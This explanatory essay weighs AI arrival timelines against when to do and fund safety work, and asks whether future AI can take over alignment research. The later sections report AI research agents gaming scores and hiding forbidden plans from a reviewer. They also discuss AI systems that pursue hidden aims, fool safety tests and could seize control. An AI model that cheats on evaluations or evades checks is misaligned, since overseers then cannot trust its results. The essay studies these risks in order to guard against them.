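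Someone with shorter timelines must apply a larger discount. If Kokotajlo's median of 2030 marks the deadline, a five-year project begun in 2026 keeps less than half its value, so it must be more than twice as good as the quick alternative. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

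Ord thinks founding a research field can have a large impact because fields and movements can compound. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. On Ord's probabilities, a project that takes ten years keeps between 50% and 80% of its value, so a field that multiplies its founders' work many times over is still well worth founding. A field also has an advantage over a book because its first researchers can do useful work long before it is mature.

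These examples are all successes, though. A fair estimate of the value of founding a field would also count failed attempts, and Ord doesn't list any. His general advice is more cautious than his examples. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

If transformative AI takes a long time to arrive, the world may change as much as the technology. If it arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, both could be different. China might have caught up in making chips, and mass unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A new field that trains people to influence today's officials, or to study the quirks of today's models, may be of little use by then. Ord also warns that if years pass without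 a transformation, the public may dismiss people who said one was close.

Some readers think *Broad Timelines* gives too much weight to the possibility that advanced AI arrives late. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argues that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work does little harm if AI turns out to be further off. Another doubts that it does so little harm, objecting that Anthropic and others have used the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify building more advanced systems. If advanced AI was still far off, that work would have brought it closer.

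Ord thinks different people can prepare for different arrival dates. He compares the situation to a town below a volcano that might erupt within a year or stay quiet for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, and that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

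## Models of spending against an uncertain deadline

Ord's advice to prepare for both early and late arrival leaves open how to divide effort between the two. Several people have built mathematical models to answer that question, some for researchers choosing what to work on and others for donors choosing how much to give each year. Cotton-Barratt's model starts from the value of one more unit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty.

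### Logarithmic returns

In an essay that preceded his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt considers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. People could estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but they don't know the cost of solving these problems even to the nearest factor of ten. He supposes that each one is solved once total spending reaches some threshold, and that spending achieves nothing before then. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, he suggests treating each factor of ten within the plausible range as equally likely to contain it.

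If the plausible range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of having solved the problem by the time total resources reach *z* is

ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Every tenfold increase in work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds about 7.5. If the range runs from *x* to *y* and researchers will do *z* years of work in total, one extra researcher-year adds 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*)) to the chance of success, so its value is proportional to 1 ÷ *z*. In this example, an extra year adds about 0.1 percentage points if the total is 100 researcher-years, and 0.001 points if it is 10,000.

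Cotton-Barratt admits that this is never exactly true, and it can fail badly when people know something about the difficulty. If any solution needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of the new ideas, the first 1,000 researcher-years can't solve the problem, however good the ideas are. If a slow but dependable method would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps at that point. A later essay by Cotton-Barratt applies the same approach to a range of related problems, which is closer to what a research field faces.

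### Work for early and late arrival

In the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt compares two scenarios. In S (soon), people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years. In L (later), it comes 20 to 70 years away. He leaves out anything beyond that because current work probably matters less for it. Each scenario has four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the scenario happens.
- *r* is the total work people will have put into the problem by the time they need a solution, including future work, weighted by how relevant it is.
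- *n* is the usefulness of a unit of work done now compared with one done just before AI arrives, which puts a number on nearsightedness.
- *v* is the value of an extra unit of work now, from its chance of averting a catastrophe.

With logarithmic returns, an extra unit raises the chance of solving the problem in proportion to *n* ÷ *r*. The solution only matters if the scenario happens, so *v* is proportional to *p* × *n* ÷ *r*. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

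*v*(S) ÷ *v*(L) = [*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*n*(S) ÷ *n*(L)] × [*r*(L) ÷ *r*(S)]

The last fraction is inverted because each unit of work is worth less when more is done in total. If AI arrives late, there are more years in which to do the work, and the world is probably richer.

The full version has one more factor, for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt drops it because it is usually small. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the answer would change by a factor of two.

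He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs. Their median guesses were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for nearsightedness and 10 for total work. The product is about 3.3. On these guesses, AI was between four and five times as likely to come later as early, but an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much if it was aimed at early arrival.

This "direct-value" model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thinks that is wrong, so he also models the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and feeds on what people have already done. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. What matters is how big an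 addition one unit makes to the work done so far, *h*:

*v*(S) ÷ *v*(L) = [*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*h*(L) ÷ *h*(S)]

The median guess was that the later problem had already received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He concludes that neither kind of work is hugely better than the other. He thinks work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more people and attention, which fits Ord's case for building capacity first. He leans weakly towards doing more for early arrival. Part of his reason is psychological, since few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time because AI didn't come soon.

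The models' inputs are weak evidence for their conclusions. Eight people guessed the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios comes from five guesses made without discussion. Guesses about total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every term and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a grant of $119,670 for him to estimate the inputs properly, partly by checking how well people in the past had predicted which measures would help against a coming problem.

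### The same models with current forecasts

The probability ratio of 0.22 is out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent forecasting methods now give earlier dates than before, and that optimists and pessimists have moved closer together.

The table shows the results of rerunning both models with newer probabilities and the 2015 medians for everything else. The last three rows are illustrations calculated for this report. They use Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and a rough reading of Ord's range as a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, 60% within 20 and 85% within 70.

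| Probabilities | What counts as "soon" | *p*(S) ÷ *p*(L) | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' median, 2015 | within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 20 years | 2.4 | 36 | 7.2 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 5 years | 0.31 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | by 2030 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

With the dividing line still at 20 years, both models now favour work for early arrival by a wide margin. But few people today are choosing between a plan for the next 20 years and a plan for the 50 after that. Cotton-Barratt says the line is somewhat arbitrary and should sit where the strategies differ. If it moves to five years, Ord's probabilities give nearly the same results as the 20-year line gave in 2015, with the direct-value model favouring work for early arrival and the growth model close to even.

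The other inputs have probably changed too. In 2015, colleagues thought more of the work so far had addressed late arrival than early arrival. Researchers can now experiment on current AI systems, and much of that work is most relevant if AI arrives soon. If twice as much work has now addressed early arrival as late arrival, the growth model gives 0.15 for the third row, which strongly favours building a field for the longer run.

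### How much to give each year

A donor who wants to spend her money before it stops being useful has a related problem, because she doesn't know when that will be. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) offers a simple model that divides her fund among the possible dates. If she knew that AI would transform the world in five years, she would give away 20% of the fund each year, and if she knew it would take ten, she would give 10%. If the two are equally likely, she can put half the fund on each plan, which means giving 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five if AI has not yet transformed the world. With a range of possible dates and a median of seven years, she should begin at about 20% and then taper off. The model ignores investment returns.

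Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. A single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Three quantities change over time:

- Money earns a return and falls as the funder spends it. The assumed return starts at 20% a year, because the effective altruism movement had been attracting new donors, and declines to 8.5%.
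- Research grows with spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. The stock loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date.
- Influence grows with spending raised to the power of 0.2, so doubling the budget buys 15% more. It gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, and half of it is gone in less than three years.

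Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (*P*). If AGI arrives when preparedness is *P*, the chance that it goes well is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*P* − *P*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success a little at the bottom, a lot around *P*₀, where the chance is 50%, and a little again at the top. The constant *l* sets how steep the middle is. To score a spending plan, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives at each date by the chance of success at that date, and add up the results. They also discount later dates by 2% a year, to allow for other disasters that might make the work useless. A computer then searches for the plan with the highest score.

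The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. AI safety counts as easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium at 10% and hard at 4%.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The essay gives slightly different figures for the hard case in different places. At the time, donors concerned about AI were spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that these donors should probably spend more.

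Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty raises the best rate if the median is 2030, but lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder far below the steep part gains little from spending a bit more now, so if there is time, she does better to let the money grow until she has enough to reach the steep part. If time is short, the money won't grow enough for that to work.

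Getting the schedule right matters most when time is short. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improves the score by 39% in the medium case with a median deadline of 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a median of 2050. These gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%.

The size of the fund makes a bigger difference. The score is 0.32 with a starting fund of $4 billion, 0.09 with $400 million, and 0.67 with $40 billion. The first $4 billion raises the score about seven times as much per dollar as the next $36 billion.

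The model has about 40 inputs, which Cook guessed. He says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more." A month after publication, he replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for plans that did well across many random draws. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. That was still more than donors were spending, but far below 35%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with aggressive timelines. Shorter timelines call for faster spending in each model, but the best rates differ widely.

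### Trammell's criticisms

Philip Trammell, an economist who has built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, thought Cook and Corlouer's work was broadly on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. One of his two main criticisms was that a donor who controls only part of that budget has to consider what other donors are doing and how they will respond. His own models treat the problem as a game between donors, which he said partly explains why his conclusions differ.

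Suppose, for example, that donors should together spend 10% of their money each year, and that one donor holds a tenth of the total. She should spend 73% of her fund this year if the others spend 3% of theirs, and nothing if they spend 15%. The others may also cut back when they see her giving. Cook replied that donors worried about AI catastrophe share a goal, so treating them as one actor works well enough.

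Trammell also criticized the model for mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One was in the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive and spends some of the remaining money in a last push. The value of that late spending depended on whether the inputs were in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook answered that the main results assume no such spending. The later runs with ranges allow it, so they are more exposed to the problem. Trammell advised anyone who wanted actual numbers to start from this model but check the details very carefully.

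### Other people's money

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that a funder's money grows smoothly, in proportion to the amount it already has. Their $4 billion figure was a share of about $32 billion held by effective altruist donors, and $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

The opposite shock may be coming. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's stock-market debut in 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. Its size also depends on the share price, and no one has said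 how much would go to AI safety.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument from Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project that detects new pathogens, for giving before such a wave arrives. If a lot of money will reach your favourite charities next year, your dollars are worth more this year. The argument works well in Cook and Corlouer's model, where returns diminish within each year, so a dollar does more in a year when others give little. It is weaker in Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, which counts only the total by the deadline, so an early dollar has an advantage only if AI might arrive before the wave does.

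MacAskill draws nearly the opposite conclusion for large donors. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss keeping most philanthropic money invested until AI begins to improve itself rapidly. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI workers would then make large sums much easier to use. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

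Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that a large donor should give 30–50% of their budget before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% suggested in a draft by MacAskill. Other donors who expect advanced AI already own AI shares, so their money will grow too. A billion dollars might be half of all the relevant giving this year, but if it grew tenfold, it could be $10 billion in a year when others give a trillion.

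Logarithmic returns support this reply. If one donor's gift and everyone else's both grow tenfold, her gift is ten times larger but each dollar does a tenth as much good, so she has gained nothing. Saving does more good only if her money grows faster than theirs or if money in general buys more later. MacAskill relies heavily on the second possibility. His argument also depends on donors being able to scale up quickly when the time comes. Carol N doubts that they can, because organisations need years of practice and trust before they can use large sums well.

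### Why direct workers and funders get different advice

The models so far count success as avoiding catastrophe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, also considers how good the future would be afterwards. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. There are two ways to have an impact:

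takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two researchers each estimated how good the future would be in these worlds if there were no takeover. One gave scores of 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both therefore rated 2035 highest. They thought a very fast transition in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power, while a late one would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. (The first researcher's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 but leaves the order unchanged.)

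These scores mean that preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly make a difference even if AI research were automated by 2027, because they can start today, they already know the leading AI companies, and relatively few other people would have time to help. Funders need longer because money takes time to turn into useful work. If AI comes very soon, there won't be enough trained people or established organisations to use tens of billions of dollars. With another decade, donors could increase their grants gradually, new groups could grow, and AI labour might be available to hire. Forethought concludes that work on preventing AI takeover has the most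 leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years, with people who do the work directly aiming at the earlier part of that range and funders at the later part.

For work on improving the future beyond survival, the note tentatively favours dates more than ten years away. A later transition probably carries less risk of takeover, so the improvement is more likely to matter. Longer timelines also allow more research into what to aim for, though the AI safety community might by then have less influence over whoever builds the technology. Forethought is unsure which effect is larger.

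Leverage has to be multiplied by probability. A funder who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should aim at 2027 unless her money would achieve more than three times as much in the later case. The researchers also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. Even if their estimates are right, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is small compared with the twentyfold spread in the guesses Cotton-Barratt's colleagues made about total work.

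### What the models leave out

Each model treats AI's arrival date as beyond the funder's control, but some of the money pays for laws and agreements that might delay it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the value of such a delay. It starts from a guess that an AI far beyond human ability would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built immediately, and that each further year of alignment work would lower this by one percentage point. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it adds less than one point of risk from other sources. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change are far below that, and even his one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics over the next century averages about 0.03 points a year. The conclusion depends on the one-point guess, which no data support. A steady yearly reduction is compatible with logarithmic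 returns if total alignment work grows exponentially, because the logarithm of that total then rises linearly.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the pace of development as a choice. In one of its examples, a developer uses up a 12-month lead by pausing and moving its research computing to safety, so that safety knowledge grows about twice as fast. Pausing later may be better, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But a developer that waits goes through the earlier dangers without protection.

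The spending models also assume that money never does harm. Spending can only add to research and influence in Cook and Corlouer's equations. They acknowledge that large sums might draw attention to AI and speed up its development, but they leave this out of the model. Anyone persuaded by DiGiovanni's argument about unforeseen side effects would say the model omits the main problem. Cook and Corlouer consider research by outsiders their biggest omission, especially for people with long timelines. If universities and companies will do most of the necessary work anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends.

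These models also don't help much with the unclear goal in premise 2. "Preparedness" is a single number that always rises with research, which assumes that the research is useful. Neither Cotton-Barratt's models nor Cook and Corlouer's include a funder who learns which work is worth funding, so they omit the value of information. Dickens recognises that later donations benefit from better information, but he doesn't know how much, so he spreads his giving evenly.

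The models also compare AI safety work only with other AI safety work. Cotton-Barratt chose this limit because nobody has a good way to weigh existential risk against ordinary benefits such as lives saved from malaria. A donor could therefore follow the best spending schedule and still do less good than by buying bednets.

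## Whether the research can be left to future AI systems

The spending models assume that people do the safety research. AI systems may soon do it faster and more cheaply, in which case human work done now would add little and premise 4 would be much weaker. Suppose returns are logarithmic and people would put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem before anyone needed the solution. If AI systems then add the equivalent of 99,000 more, an extra human researcher-year is worth a hundredth of what it would have been without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about medicine in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If AI is about to transform drug discovery, paying human researchers to search for drugs mostly helps in the years before that happens.

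The calculation assumes that the AI labour will arrive in time and be good enough to use. It also treats human and AI labour as substitutes, although human work done now could make the later AI labour more productive. If a researcher-year spent today on better tests made all of that AI labour 1% more productive, it would be worth about 990 ordinary researcher-years.

### Ten faults and a score to improve

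The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any method that made it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

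Scores improved for all ten faults. The best method for each fault also beat the original model on a separate test, which the agents had not been working towards, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults did not disappear, however. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy comparisons, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

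Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas, and received 30, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a person cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips, which is less than eight hours of one person's time.

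Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing how well they worked, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. These caveats do less to explain why thirty runs that began from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. For faults that people can already measure, automated trial and error seems to be replacing much of what a researcher used to contribute.

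### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research questions without giving it a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

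The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments without help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts were not good enough, but they added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research as they needed to.

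Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are also known for expecting AI to change the world slowly, though the team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures.

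Evidence from inside the companies fits both studies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI's research staff now run agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of their own. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce. The company writes that people "still set our research priorities".

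None of this is a safe basis for premise 4. Newer models have already overtaken the ones used in both experiments, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A case for human research that relies on what agents could not do in the summer of 2026 may no longer hold by the time a new doctoral student graduates. The better replies would still apply if agents became as able as the best human researchers.

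### Choosing the task and checking the answer

Chen's agents started from existing human work. Without the survey of published research, they closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%, though this comes from a single run. Of their proposals for sycophancy, 98% built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. People had also built the public tests. Chen and colleagues say that when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, the agents have nothing to work towards.

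Checking safety research done by AI systems may be harder than assigning it to them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that these systems could lead people to release a dangerous AI even without trying to deceive anyone. A developer eventually has to estimate the overall probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Since nobody can safely measure this directly, the developer has to combine indirect evidence, and people are bad at doing so in ways they don't notice.

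Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If their blind spots are unrelated, one dangerous system in 1,000 will pass all three, but if they all miss the same systems, one in ten will. A developer who wrongly assumes the blind spots are unrelated could therefore underestimate the chance of a dangerous system passing by a factor of 100, even with the correct miss rate for each test. Bowkis and colleagues expect blind spots to overlap more when copies of one model do most of the research, because the copies share their training.

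Human researchers make mistakes too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that an "aether" carried light, and later experiments and theory corrected this mistake. But developers may release a misaligned system before anyone corrects the research that found it safe. AI mistakes may also be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and a human reviewer would not think to check for some errors. For example, an agent might give a test for hidden aims a file name that reveals its purpose to the model.

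The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. He divides the work into three kinds by how people judge it. People can judge the first by whether it improves a number, as in Chen's experiment. The second resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. The third is conceptual, such as working out what an argument for a system's safety should contain, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds and using them to find better ways to check the third. For example, automated researchers might run thousands of experiments on whether a debate between two AI systems helps a human judge reach the right answer, using questions with known answers.

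The plan's success depends on whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle overlapping evidence, and neither side has data that would settle the question. Both sides still recommend developing better ways to check research that people cannot easily judge. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for AI systems to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Donors therefore have a reason to fund the training of researchers now, even if they expect AI to do most of the research later.

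### Trusting the researcher

Even a very good method of checking would be less reliable if the AI researcher tried to defeat it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheats became the reported method for any fault. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only cheating that the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case of cheating, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of overlap.

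Leaving alignment research to AI seems circular, because people would need an aligned AI before they could trust it to do the work. Carlsmith proposes first building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone able to do that could also build the less capable system. He also expects that any AI able to take control from humanity would be able to do research at this level. If so, systems capable of the research will probably exist for at least some time before any AI can take control, and the difficulty is getting them to do it honestly.

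Under this plan, each generation of AI helps to align the next. Chen and colleagues tried one such step by having Claude Sonnet 5, the slightly weaker model, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix.

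A long chain also gives errors more chances to get through. If every handover had a 5% chance of approving a misaligned successor, there would be about a 40% chance of approving at least one over ten handovers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) accepts that people may eventually have to hand over almost all the work of managing AI risk, including strategic decisions. It recommends handing over to systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires.

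The prospect of automated research means people should start by making the first automated researcher trustworthy, rather than by aligning a superintelligence, which they may never have to do themselves. They will have no earlier trustworthy system to help them build that first researcher.

### The safety tax

How much help people will need, and when, is the subject of two essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose models of early and late arrival came a decade earlier. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, imagines a technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. At each level of capability, the safety tax is the amount people must have invested in safety to avert the danger, divided by the amount they have invested in capability. With a tax of 10%, every $100 million spent on making the technology more powerful calls for $10 million spent on making it safe. (A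 similar term, "alignment tax", usually means the ability a model loses when its developers make it safer. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) tries to give that idea a mathematical definition, which its users had lacked.)

For some problems, the safety tax falls once somebody finds a solution. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in ever larger buildings. Other problems keep coming back, as in computer security, where each new kind of system has new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to fall between these two patterns. The tax starts low because a weak technology can do little harm. It peaks while people are learning how to make the technology safe, then settles at the cost of applying what they have learned. If safety needed only 0.1% as much investment as capability at the peak, the tax would be fairly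 easy to pay. If it needed a thousand times as much, rival developers would have to cooperate to an extraordinary degree.

Unlike other technologies, AI can do the research itself. Suppose the tax is 10%, so each dollar spent on capability research requires 10 cents on safety. If AI then makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, each dollar spent on capability will require 50 cents on safety.

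In the second essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt suggests that the peak will come when AI is mildly to moderately better than people at research and strategic planning. Weaker systems would struggle to gather enough power to threaten humanity. By the time much stronger ones exist, their predecessors will probably have worked out general methods for keeping AI safe. In between, AI may have automated capability research but not safety research, because progress in capability is easier to score. Chen's results weaken this last point a little, since they show that some safety problems can be scored too, though not the ones that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

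Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should keep working on the safety of the first roughly human-level systems, because that period comes first and nobody can deal with it later. They should also lay the political groundwork for accepting a high safety tax at the peak, and speed up the uses of AI that would help with either task. He is not very confident about where the peak lies, but his view gives a reason to leave the safety of very advanced superintelligence mostly to later researchers, human or not.

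The safety tax might be smaller than it sounds. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, suggests reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If such an agent cost twenty times as much as an ordinary one and did 1% of the work, the total cost would rise by 19%. However, developers would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and a capable system with bad aims might cause harm during a task that looked routine.

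The period in which AI is useful for safety research but not yet too dangerous may also be short. Forethought expects little time to use AI labour under human control if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, and more time if progress is slower. One of Ord's reasons for starting early is serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, which limits how far extra AI workers can make up for lost time. In ninety days, researchers could run 4,320 half-hour experiments one after another, but only thirty that took three days each. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help with alignment, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace with capability.

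### Which unclear questions can wait

An outcome can be unclear for technical, strategic or moral reasons, and AI systems will not be equally useful for all three.

Technical questions are the easiest to hand over to AI, at least where a test exists. A researcher who starts today on routine fixes for faults that can already be measured has good reason to expect that AI agents will soon do this work better. Building a test for a fault that nobody can yet measure is a safer choice. The hardest technical task to hand over is the final judgement that a system is safe, because a developer that lets an AI make this judgement needs some other reason to trust that AI.

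The main obstacle to leaving strategic questions to future AI systems is timing. AI may become very good at drafting treaties or predicting the effects of a law, but some decisions have to be made sooner. Forethought expects major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Training officials and negotiating treaties also take years, even with excellent advice from AI. And a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the group then controlled the superintelligence too, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

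Some bargains are possible only while no one knows who will win. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to sign, so negotiating such an agreement can't be left to a superintelligent AI.

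Moral questions are the hardest to hand over with confidence, because nobody can check the answers. In a discussion below his second essay, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two kinds of philosophical ability. The weaker kind is the ability to reason well about questions whose factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train for it using questions whose answers they know and the AI doesn't, and he expects very advanced systems to have it to some degree. The stronger kind also covers questions with no factual answer to compare against, such as what makes anything good, and he doesn't claim that AI will have it. Will Aldred, who was arguing with him, gave a 30–40% chance that, without special effort by its developers, a superintelligence that did what its users intended would be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe through philosophical mistakes.

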